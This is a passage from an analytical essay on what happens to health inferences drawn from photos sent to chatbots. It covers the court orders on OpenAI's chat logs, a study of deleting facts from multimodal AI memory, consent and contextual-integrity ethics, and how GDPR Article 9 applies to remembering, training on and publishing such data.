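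The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI complied. In July 2026 the publishers, suing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had continued deleting logs after the order. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026), and in August it told the court that it had not violated the order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). A user who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 therefore can't be sure whether OpenAI still has it.

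According to the publishers' filing, OpenAI also told the court that even material marked for deletion ordinarily stays for 30 days "so that we can go back". During that time, OpenAI can still recover the chat, though the user can't.

### Handing chats to the other side

The court also made OpenAI give chats to the publishers, who had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI picked these at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024 and removed identifying details.

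OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Judge Wang had given enough weight to privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) notes that the ruling applied to 16 copyright lawsuits combined into one proceeding.

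Deleting a chat did give some protection here. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the sample excluded deleted and temporary chats. The publishers complain that they lost evidence because OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations as deletions continued. But where users had deleted those chats themselves, OpenAI was doing what it had promised.

The case also shows how hard it is to make conversations anonymous. In December 2025 OpenAI produced the sample after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. These protected users well, but Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, which the publishers could use only because it revealed more of what people had written.

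Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied books and articles. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI told the court its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats. That is about one in 830,000. The publishers say the sample is skewed and want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it. But if the count is even roughly right, nearly all the people whose chats OpenAI handed over had no connection with the dispute.

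*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial. The 20 million chats end in November 2024, so they don't include the forearm conversation, but a future lawsuit could seek newer chats.

### Deleting the record but not the fact

Deleting a chat, file or memory removes a record, but *fact-level deletion* succeeds only if the fact can no longer be recovered from the user's remaining data. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI agents that remember both text and pictures could achieve this.

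The researchers invented 113 people and gave each one 20 facts, ten to delete and ten to keep. The facts covered location, profession, preferences, relationships and possessions, but not health. For 38 of these people, the researchers also generated 536 pictures, each tagged with the fact it illustrated. Some pictures showed the fact openly, for example on a badge, while others only hinted at it. The test cases, or probes, were the 300 facts marked for deletion that had a visual clue of either kind.

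In the main test, the researchers deleted a fact's text and every picture tagged to it. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from Anthropic, the pictures tagged to facts the person had kept, and asked what it could infer about things such as the person's preferences. Three models from different companies judged the answer. They were given the deleted fact and the question, but not the pictures. The answer counted as a leak if at least two of them decided that it revealed the deleted fact.

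One invented person had deleted the fact "prefers warm tropical waters for diving". Seven pictures remained, including ones of a tropical coast, a coral reef and a diving watch. No single picture contained the preference, but the model inferred it from several together, and all three judges counted this as a leak.

| What the model had to work with | Facts recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The deleted fact's own pictures | 146 of 300 | 48.7% |
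| Only pictures tagged to other facts | 36 of 300 | 12.0% |
| The same pictures, with GPT-4o as the model | 28 of 300 | 9.3% |
| Real stock photos in place of generated pictures | 30 of 282 | 10.6% |
| Pictures plus whatever Mem0, a commercial memory system, retrieved after deletion | 49 of 300 | 16.3% |
| The text of the remaining facts, without pictures | 55 of 300 | 18.3% |
| Neither pictures nor text | 0 of 300 | 0.0% |
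| Pictures belonging to other people | 1 of 300 | 0.3% |

The last two rows are controls, which show that the model was not just guessing and that the judges rarely flagged leaks where there were none. Two researchers from the study, rather than outsiders, also checked 100 of the verdicts. They agreed with each other on 94% and with the model judges on 92% on average.

Deleting a fact's own pictures along with its text cut the share of facts the model could still recover from 48.7% to 12.0%. ChatGPT users miss this benefit when they delete a chat but leave the photo in Library. The remaining 12.0%, or 36 facts, are harder to deal with because the clues are in pictures the user chose to keep. The model could not recover 17 of these facts from the remaining text alone, so a text-only check would have missed them.

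Some of these leaks are debatable. The diver had kept facts about snorkelling at weekends and owning a diving watch, which made the deleted preference easy to guess. A user might not call that a failure to delete. The probes also asked the model directly what it could infer, so they measure what it could recover if asked, not how often an assistant would mention a deleted fact unprompted.

One system in the test works rather like ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option. It keeps the full conversation and adds an instruction not to reveal the forgotten fact. Across 1,053 text questions, it revealed 17.0% of the facts, while systems that removed the text revealed less than 1%. ChatGPT's option may work differently, so 17.0% is not an estimate for it, but the result shows the risk of hiding a fact instead of deleting it.

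### The cost of removing more

Wang and Zhang then tried "content-aware deletion", in which a model checked the pictures left after the usual deletion and removed any that seemed related to the deleted fact. Recovery fell from 36 of 300 facts (12.0%) to six (2.0%). One of the six was among the original 36 leaks, and the other five were new. The researchers attribute the new leaks to the judges' inconsistency or to the model detecting the remaining clues more easily once other pictures had been removed.

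This removed 381 of the 1,812 retained pictures (21.0%). The dataset has only 536 pictures, so they are presumably counted again for each deleted fact. On average, the user would lose between one and two of about six remaining pictures each time they deleted a fact.

Suppose the user from the forearm example wants the assistant to forget that they take sertraline. The medicine box also appears on the bedside table in a photo of a new lamp. Content-aware deletion might remove that photo too, which the user may not want. The system could show them the photo and let them decide whether to delete it, or it could crop out the box.

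The study also offers a formula for how completely a system deletes a fact:

*Forgetting completeness = representations of the fact that the system deletes ÷ all representations of the fact*

A representation is any form in which the fact survives. The researchers count eight types: the text entry, the picture, a numerical version of each that the system uses for search, links in a graph of related facts, visual clues, conclusions drawn from the fact, and patterns in the assistant's behaviour.

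If a system deletes only the note "has contact dermatitis", it has removed one of eight items, so the deletion is 12.5% complete. If it also deletes the photo, both numerical versions and the links, it has removed five of the eight, or 62.5%. The visual clues, the conclusions and the behaviour remain. For example, the assistant might keep recommending fragrance-free soap because it had concluded that the user needs it.

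The formula treats every representation as equally important, so it is a poor measure of risk and works better as a checklist of places to look. On the text questions, the system with a completeness of 1/8 leaked 0.3% of facts and the one with 5/8 leaked 0.4%, which is practically the same.

Recovery rates for health facts could be higher or lower. A brief rash may appear in only one photo, so deleting that photo would probably remove the visual evidence. Diabetes or long-term medication could leave clues in many pictures. Possessions may be the closest comparison, since a medicine box is a possession, and the model recovered 15.2% of possessions from other pictures.

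Most of the pictures were synthetic. The real ones were stock photos that the researchers found by searching for the text of each fact, so they don't show what a model could recover from one person's photo library.

### What "deleted" can honestly mean

When a provider says a chat is deleted, it can honestly mean that the chat is gone from the user's account and that the company will erase its own copy by a certain date, unless a stated exception applies. It should not imply that the photo and the memory are gone too if they have to be deleted separately. To keep a promise like "We have forgotten this about you", the provider would have to check everything else the user has stored, and it could still miss something.

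People also delete chats for different reasons. Someone tidying a long chat history may want to keep the photo in case the rash returns, while someone who regrets sending it wants every copy gone. OpenAI could serve both by listing the Library photo and the saved memory when the user deletes the chat, and asking which to delete as well.

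## Does agreeing to one answer mean agreeing to everything that follows?

The user who sent a photo of the rash on their forearm and asked what it showed clearly agreed to receive an answer. It is less clear whether they also agreed to have the exchange saved as a memory, used as a training example or published on a public page. The law has its own rules on this, but what consent covers is first an ethical question.

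### What makes consent valid

Consent can make an act acceptable that would otherwise be wrong, as when a surgeon operates on a patient. In medicine and research, it usually requires that the person understands what they are agreeing to, can refuse without losing something they need, agrees to this particular act, and can change their mind later. A user's request for an answer about their own photo easily meets all four conditions, but later uses of that answer, such as keeping it in memory or logs or training on it, meet them less well.

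OpenAI's help pages disclose memory and training. But knowing that ChatGPT remembers things in general is different from knowing that it will record this diagnosis, which did not exist when the user sent the photo. Nissenbaum (2019) writes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that "choosing is not mere picking," because people have to understand what they are consenting to. Users are even less likely to imagine a contractor reading the chat for training. Meta also did not make clear at first that posts to its feed were public.

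ChatGPT users can turn off memory and training and still get an answer. However, training is on by default, and someone who has never opened the settings has not decided whether to allow it. Meta's app offered a worse choice if, as one guide reported, users could send a chat to a friend only by posting it publicly.

Consent to one act doesn't cover another just because the same company performs both. A patient who lets a doctor examine a mole has not agreed to appear in a textbook. Similarly, a user who asks "What is this rash?" is requesting an answer, not training or publication. Remembering the rash is closer to the request, at least if the memory later helps with the same rash.

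The last condition is that the user can withdraw. A user can delete a memory, but can't remove a chat from a model already trained on it or recall the copies strangers made of a public page. If a use is hard to undo, the company should make sure beforehand that the user understands and wants it.

### Why consent might carry over

Accepting a service's terms normally counts as agreeing to them, whether or not the user has read them. Mainz (2022) points out in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that some accounts treat consent as an act of communication. On those accounts, people can consent through their actions without intending to give up that much privacy. OpenAI also lets users reverse much of what they agreed to. Samir Ahmed, a team lead for personalisation at the company, told Axios that users can delete any memory or tell ChatGPT what not to remember.

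Many people also expect an adviser to remember them. A doctor who examined the rash would put it in the notes, and a patient who had to explain it again at the next visit would be annoyed. Some users want chatbots to remember them too. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users whether they would give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalised answers. The average response was 62.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

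Remembered facts can also help in ways nobody could list in advance. ChatGPT suggested an extra travel vaccination to Christina Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI based on lab results she had uploaded earlier. It could not have done this if it had been limited to using those results for the question she uploaded them with.

Asking for permission every time has a drawback too, because people start to treat the question as an obstacle, as they do with cookie banners. If ChatGPT asked before saving each memory, many people would press "Yes" without reading, and OpenAI would have a record of consent from people who didn't know what they had agreed to.

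The argument that users agreed to the terms is the weakest of these. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of AI developers' privacy policies, concluded that the companies were training on chats unless their policies explicitly ruled it out, although the policies used vague words such as "may". Some of those policies have since changed. Nissenbaum sees overwhelming evidence that privacy policies fail to give people control over their information.

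Continuity and usefulness are much better arguments, but only for remembering. Wadsworth Kaplan didn't need OpenAI to train a model on her lab results or show them to anyone else.

### Why consent might stop at the answer

The user asked one question for one purpose and then closed the app. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, treats users' attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far they expect later use of memory to extend.

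The user also couldn't know what the assistant would find, and wanting to hear an unknown result is different from wanting it on file.

People can reasonably accept a record without knowing what it will contain if they know the rules for it. Patients can't predict what a doctor will find, and doctors record it without asking again, but patients know roughly who can read their medical notes and that doctors have a duty of confidence. Many chatbot users don't know the rules for what is recorded about them.

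A record also carries different kinds of risk from an answer. The user can question an answer immediately, but a record may leave out the answer's caveats, affect conversations about other subjects, and reach other readers, such as a flatmate or a court. Nissenbaum similarly argues that ten people who each glimpse your shopping trolley on different days affect your privacy differently from one party that records everything.

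*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. The study analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and found personal health information in 21% of them. Users had not explicitly requested more than 95% of the memory entries, close to the share that Dash and colleagues found. Both studies relied on language models and keyword searches, so the exact figures are uncertain.

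### Contextual integrity

Consent is only one way to judge these uses. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of its setting, rather than as secrecy or even control over information. Telling a doctor about your symptoms doesn't reduce your privacy, but the doctor would violate it by telling your employer.

A full description of an information flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information passes. Consent is one such term. Others include "in confidence", "with notice" and "required by law". If a description leaves out any part, readers may interpret it in different ways. Here are the five parts for the forearm photo.

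| | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Terms of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | The user | The assistant and the company that runs it | The user | A photo of a rash, and a question | In return for an answer |
| Remembering | The assistant, from one chat | The same assistant in later chats, and possibly people it writes to | The user, or a partner if the medicine is theirs | A diagnosis, perhaps without "looks most like", and perhaps a medicine | Often without a request; stays until deletion |
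| Training | The company | Reviewers, people who prepare the data, and the model | The same people | The conversation, perhaps with the photo, minus some personal details | Unless the user opts out; no withdrawal from a finished model |
| Publishing | The user, perhaps by mistake | Anyone | The same people | The conversation and, on some services, the photo | No confidentiality; readers can keep copies |

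Publishing changes the recipient from one service to anyone, and training brings in reviewers the user has never heard of. Remembering is harder to classify because the company already has the transcript. The main change is in how the company uses it, and none of the theory's five parts directly describes use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth part, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. Without it, the theory would have trouble explaining what is wrong with a health note affecting an answer about birthday cakes.

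Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which analysts infer more revealing facts from simpler ones. The American retailer Target, for example, used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. In Nissenbaum's view, a company's right to hold purchase records doesn't settle what it may do with the inference that a customer is pregnant. Likewise, an assistant may be entitled to receive a photo of a kitchen without being entitled to record that someone there takes an antidepressant.

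A flow of information that breaks a norm can still be justified. Nissenbaum would first consider the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values, and finally the purposes of the setting. In health care, patients who worry about where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away. Chatbot users who worry about a lasting record may leave out a symptom and get a worse answer. But the purposes of health care can also count against a patient's wishes, for example when public health officials need information to contain a disease.

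The theory is weak here because chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a doctor will expect notes and confidentiality, while someone who treats it as a search engine may expect neither. Nissenbaum concedes that it may be impossible to find an established norm to compare a new technology against, but thinks it is still worth describing the flow of information and weighing its effects.

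### The right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that people need protection against what companies conclude about them, as well as control over the data they supply. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them in EU law. Their proposed right covers inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but contribute to important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

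1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference and supply more information, although the company wouldn't have to change its mind.

The answer about the rash would probably pass the first two tests, because the user supplied the photo for that purpose. The saved memory would be harder to justify, because a diagnosis of dermatitis is irrelevant to most later conversations and its reliability is doubtful. ChatGPT often misdiagnosed skin photos when Bhagwat and colleagues tested it. Wachter and Mittelstadt also reject user expectations as a defence, because a practice can become normal without being justifiable.

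Mainz defends an opposing view, the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith sends his friend Tom, a doctor, pictures of himself connected to a dialysis machine. Tom realises that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith did not know that dialysis reveals this, and would not have wanted Tom to know. Mainz argues that Tom obtained every piece of information legitimately, so it is hard to see how he could have violated Smith's privacy by putting the pieces together.

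Mainz names Wachter and Mittelstadt among those who disagree, but mainly answers the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson. They imagine an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher works out that she has the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that she kept her right to privacy over the disorder because she never intended to disclose it.

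Mainz replies that this view would create absurd duties. Suppose a man knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. If his neighbour keeps his politics private but loves talking about his truck, the view would require the man to cover his ears.

Mainz is persuasive about drawing an inference, especially one the user has requested. The assistant does not wrong the user by noticing the sertraline box. But the principle offers much less guidance on what happens next. Mainz assumes the inference is correct and accepts that a company may still act wrongly in using it. In the case of the actress, most of the harm comes from telling the newspapers. Someone could accept the Inference Principle and still object to a health inference being saved to memory without a request or appearing on a public page.

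### Broad consent to medical research

Medical researchers have long needed permission for uses they can't yet specify. Biobanks, which store blood and other samples, often ask for *broad consent*, meaning that donors agree once to a range of future studies under stated rules. UK Biobank, for example, has samples and health data from about half a million volunteers who agreed to health-related research in general.

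The biobank analogy fits training best. A company can't say in advance what each future model will do, just as a biobank can't list every future study, and asking half a million people again each time would be impractical. Withdrawal has similar limits, because a biobank can stop using a sample but can't remove it from finished research. Broad consent suggests that people can validly agree to a category of uses without knowing each one.

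But biobank donors volunteer to contribute to research, and staff ask them about it directly. The user with the rash came for an answer, so they are more like a patient whose leftover blood goes to researchers after a test. Biobanks also limit who can use the samples and for what, usually with review by an ethics committee. An AI company decides for itself how to use chats and can change its terms. Wachter and Mittelstadt complain that companies often state their purposes so vaguely that those purposes hardly limit anything.

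The analogy with biobank consent doesn't work for memory, which is useful only because the assistant knows whose rash it was. It is even weaker for publishing, since no biobank would post a donor's diagnosis under their name. For training, a company could borrow the better parts of broad consent by asking users a direct question, limiting the purposes and accepting outside review.

### What users understand and expect

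Studies of users can show whether a company may reasonably treat silence as agreement, though they can't determine what is right. Tran and colleagues also showed each of their 300 survey participants 30 scenarios in which another organisation received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied by recipient, purpose and kind of conversation, and by whether the user had consented and whether the data was anonymous. On average, participants rated the scenarios 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness.

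Scenarios in which nobody told users that their data had been collected scored about four points lower than those in which users were asked for consent. Telling users about the collection scored almost as well as asking them first. Leaving in personal details lowered the score by about two points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by about one. But even with consent and both protections, the researchers' model gives a score of only about 41, compared with 34 without any of them.

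Participants rated training future AI models much like personalising ads or improving users' experience, with no detectable difference between the purposes. This seems to count against the idea that different uses need different answers, and it conflicts with two earlier studies that Nissenbaum cites, in which people paid attention to all five parts of an information flow. However, every scenario involved giving conversations to another organisation, which participants may have disliked whatever the purpose. They did not object to all reuse, as they were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their history to personalise its answers.

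The scenarios were hypothetical, and none concerned photos or an assistant's own memory. The sample also had higher proportions of men, Democrats and college graduates than the US population.

Interviews suggest that many users don't know what they would be agreeing to. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought an assistant remembered things only within one conversation. Others confused memory with training data, and many admitted that they didn't understand it. Someone who believes that memory ends with the conversation has not knowingly agreed to let the assistant keep a note about their health afterward.

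For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Participants were often unsure or wrong about how companies collect, share and delete data. Most accepted the privacy risks in exchange for useful answers, except when asking about abortion. Some also made exceptions for sexually transmitted infections or sexual orientation. Someone who uploads a photo can't make such an exception in advance, because they don't yet know the diagnosis. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

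### Separate answers for separate uses

Remembering, training and publishing need separate answers because they differ in who receives the information, who benefits and how much the user can undo.

A user who asks about a rash can reasonably be taken to agree to the assistant keeping a transcript that they can see and delete, and probably to it using that transcript when they return with the same rash. They have not clearly agreed to a health note that the assistant uses in conversations about other subjects. Reasonable people differ most about such notes. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another cared more about being able to mark memories as wrong or outdated. Someone with a chronic illness may want the assistant to remember everything, while someone who shares an account with family may want it to remember nothing.

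A user who asks a question about a photo has not thereby agreed to let the company train on it. People disagree about whether the company must ask first or whether clear notice and an easy opt-out are enough. Supporters of an opt-out can argue that one chat adds very little risk and helps improve a service that many people use for free. For photos of people's bodies, asking first seems the better rule, because opting out comes too late once the company has trained a model.

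Publishing is much less debatable. The user should decide separately whether to publish a conversation, knowing that strangers will be able to see it. One extra question is a small burden when the user can't take back the copies that others make.

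## What does the law require before the inference is kept or reused?

EU law also treats answering a question about a photo, remembering the inference, training on it and publishing it as separate uses of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for each use, and a stronger one if the data concerns someone's health. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American's protection depends on their state, the kind of company that holds the data and what that company has promised.

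### When an inference counts as health data

The GDPR covers information about an identifiable person, such as a diagnosis in a ChatGPT account with a name and email address. It also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. *The Digital Omnibus* (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026) explains that Article 9 prohibits companies from processing special-category data, including health data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, analysing and publishing. The company also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent or a contract.

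Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health. The note "has contact dermatitis" clearly fits this definition. The sertraline box in the forearm photo is less obvious, because someone has to infer a health condition from a box on a kitchen counter.

The leading ruling on sensitive inferences is the EU Court of Justice's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the official's partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could use it to infer the official's sexual orientation.

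The Court held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing special-category data. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin, but data "concerning" health or sex life, which could suggest that health data needs a more direct link to the person's condition. The Court rejected that reading because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would weaken the protection Article 9 is meant to give.

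That ruling strictly concerns publication and sexual orientation, but Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a commentary by lawyers, reads it as covering every sensitive category, including health. The Court confirmed this for health in October 2024, in case C-21/23, about a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. In a close parallel to the sertraline box, it held that a customer's order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for someone else.

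In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, the CJEU held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, so a wrong diagnosis gets the same protection as a right one. Article 9 also applies whether the information is about the user or someone else. If the sertraline belongs to the user's partner, the user can't consent on the partner's behalf.

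It is still unclear how far Article 9 applies to photos that reveal something about a person's health. Many photos do so by showing glasses, a walking stick or a hearing aid, and a photo service could hardly operate if it needed an Article 9 exception for each one. This uncertainty doesn't affect a photo sent with the question "What is this rash?", because the question is about health. It could matter for a photo with a medicine box in the background that the assistant never analyses.

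### What the user has to agree to

A company running a consumer chatbot cannot rely on most of the ten exceptions in Article 9. The one for medical diagnosis requires a professional with a duty of secrecy. Article 9 has no exception for carrying out a contract or for a company's legitimate interests, although both are ordinary grounds for processing data under Article 6. The main remaining options are explicit consent and the exception for data that the person has manifestly made public.

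Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a clear action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, keep the request distinct from other matters, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Article 9 also requires consent to the use of health data to be explicit and to cover specified purposes. Under the GDPR's introductory text, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, and consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree to different uses separately.

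Under settled law, therefore, a training setting that is on by default can't count as explicit consent to training on health data. A company could still argue that it relies on a different exception or that it removes health data before training.

No ruling settles whether asking about a photo of a rash is itself explicit consent to an answer. It probably is, since the user chooses the photo, writes the request and should expect the answer to involve their health. A cautious company could remove the doubt with a short notice before the first such answer.

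The company might argue that memory is part of the service the user signed up for. Meta made a similar argument to the Court about personalised content. The Court held that using data is necessary for a contract only if the company could not provide the main service without it. It thought personalisation was useful to Facebook's users but did not appear to be necessary. Memory may fail the same test, since ChatGPT works with it switched off. Even if a court accepted the contract argument, it would satisfy only Article 6, so a health note would still need explicit consent.

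Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive topics comes closer to what Article 9 requires than a general memory switch does. Whether it meets the standard depends on how clearly the opt-in screen describes the later uses.

### When a company wants to use the data for something else

Purpose limitation, in Article 5, requires a company to collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. If the company wants to reuse data without new consent, and no law authorises the reuse, Article 6(4) requires it to consider five factors. Suppose the assistant wants to use the dermatitis diagnosis in later chats:

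1. **The link between the purposes.** It is close if the user returns with the same rash and weak if they are planning a birthday party.
2. **The context of collection.** The user asked a private question and knew that the chat would stay in their history, but may not have known about a separate note.
3. **The nature of the data.** Health data makes compatibility harder to justify.
4. **The consequences.** The note might help with a later rash, repeat a mistake or appear in a message to an employer.
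5. **The safeguards.** A note that the user can see, correct and delete is easier to defend than a hidden one.

On these factors, using the diagnosis in chats about the same rash looks compatible, but using it in unrelated chats looks doubtful. These conclusions apply the general test, since the Court has not ruled on assistant memory.

A company can avoid much of this test by naming all its purposes at the start. If its privacy notice mentions training before the user sends the photo, training is arguably one of the original purposes. The company still needs a legal ground and an Article 9 exception. One stated purpose can also justify using only so much data. *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21*, by Chrysostomides Advocates & Legal Consultants, reports that the Court held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on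 time or type of data.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. It applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, or when the company used the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that the person wants links and copies removed.

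The duty to erase data has exceptions, including one for legal claims and one for legal obligations. The legal obligations exception covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a US court order does not qualify by itself. This may help explain why the 2025 agreement in the *New York Times* case released OpenAI from having to keep European users' data.

| Act | What Article 9 requires | Purpose | Erasure | How settled is this? |
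|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Explicit consent, which the request probably supplies | The purpose for which the user sent the photo | The user can have the photo and answer deleted, subject to exceptions | Settled that this is health data; argued that the request is explicit consent |
| Remembering | Explicit consent that covers keeping a health note | Probably compatible for the same rash, doubtful for unrelated chats | Yes, once the user withdraws consent | Argued by analogy with personalisation on Facebook |
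| Training | Explicit consent that covers training, unless another exception applies | Needs a clear statement beforehand or a compatibility test | Yes for the dataset; for the model, only if it contains personal data | Settled that a default setting is not explicit consent; the model's status depends on the case |
| Publishing | Explicit consent, or a deliberate and informed choice to make the data public | Separate from getting an answer | Yes, with reasonable steps to inform others | The test is settled; its use for chatbot feeds is by analogy |

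### Whether an accidental post makes health data public

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the prohibition for data that a person has "manifestly made public". If every tap on a post button met that description, the prohibition would not stop Meta, or anyone who copied its public feed, from using a post about a rash that someone had shared by mistake.

The Court set a much stricter test in the Facebook case. Meta had been linking users' accounts to data about their activity on other sites and apps, including sites on sensitive subjects. According to the ruling, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), visiting such a site does not by itself make the visit public. Pressing a button such as "Like" or "Share" does so only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, "with full knowledge of the facts", to let an unlimited number of people see the data.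 IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* explains that if no settings offer that choice, the user's explicit consent is necessary.

People who posted to Meta AI's feed in its first weeks, before Meta added a warning that posts were public, have a good argument that they did not make their health data manifestly public. Meta could respond that posting to a feed is more deliberate than pressing a button on another company's website, the situation the Court considered. That difference is real, but the test centers on whether users knew their data would be public, and Meta's early screens did little to make that clear. Meta's position is much stronger for posts made after it added the warning.

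The same test produces different results for shared links. Grok users who pressed a share button were not warned that search engines could list the page, so they did not make an informed choice to make it public. ChatGPT users who ticked "Make this chat discoverable" did make a choice, and the dispute would be about whether they understood it. Someone who creates a link for one friend has not chosen an unlimited audience.

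When a user deliberately posts sensitive data, the exception removes only the Article 9 prohibition. A company still needs an Article 6 ground, and the user can still ask for erasure. The exception also doesn't extend to the rest of the user's data. In case C-446/21, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation that it had obtained from outside its platform. By the same reasoning, if a user publishes one chat about a rash, the exception does not cover their other health chats.

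### Training on conversations

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. Its opinions guide regulators but don't bind the courts. The Board accepted that companies can sometimes develop and deploy models without consent by relying on *legitimate interest*, a legal ground in Article 6. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the Board required a case-by-case assessment and did not treat this ground as the default.

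The assessment has three steps: the company must identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that the person's rights do not outweigh it. Improving an assistant could meet the first step. The second is harder to meet if invented conversations or chats without health details would work as well. The third depends partly on what users expect. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), publishing the required information does not by itself make a use expected. A help page about training is therefore relevant evidence, but isn't enough on its own.

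The opinion did not cover special-category data or the Article 6(4) compatibility test. A company might pass all three steps for chats about recipes and still lack an Article 9 exception for a chat about a rash.

The Board also considered when a trained model is anonymous, which matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The chance that someone could extract training data about a person from the model, or obtain it through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. The assessment must include all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board concluded that storing numbers instead of files does not by itself make a model anonymous.

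For a forearm photo sent once, the technical evidence supports the company's case that its model is anonymous, since the methods tested in *OpenLVLM-MIA* were barely better than guessing at telling whether an image was in the training data. But the company has to consider everyone in that data, including people whose names and faces appear many times, and it has to document its reasons. Even if the model is anonymous, that does not make the stored training examples anonymous.

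If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the data. The opinion says that if erasing part of a dataset is not possible, they can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as that is proportionate. Such an order would be drastic for a company whose main product is the model, so a complaint about one photo is unlikely to lead to one.

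### Sensitive data that a company did not mean to collect

The Board's July 2026 guidelines, a draft for public consultation, cover companies that copy material from the web to train AI. They do not cover data a company already holds, so they apply to a provider's own chat records only by analogy.

Someone who collects millions of web pages will pick up some health data even while trying to avoid it. The Board's solution borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the Court applied the Article 9 prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". AI developers may be able to rely on this reasoning if four conditions hold:

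- their activity is relevantly similar to a search engine's;
- they collect sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent it;
- they find it difficult or impossible to tell beforehand what sensitive data they will collect;
- they take adequate measures to prevent the data from spreading.

Those measures include filtering sources in advance, deleting sensitive data as soon as developers identify it, testing the model against attempts to extract it, and filtering the model's answers. The EDPB also wants developers to consider unlearning as the methods improve.

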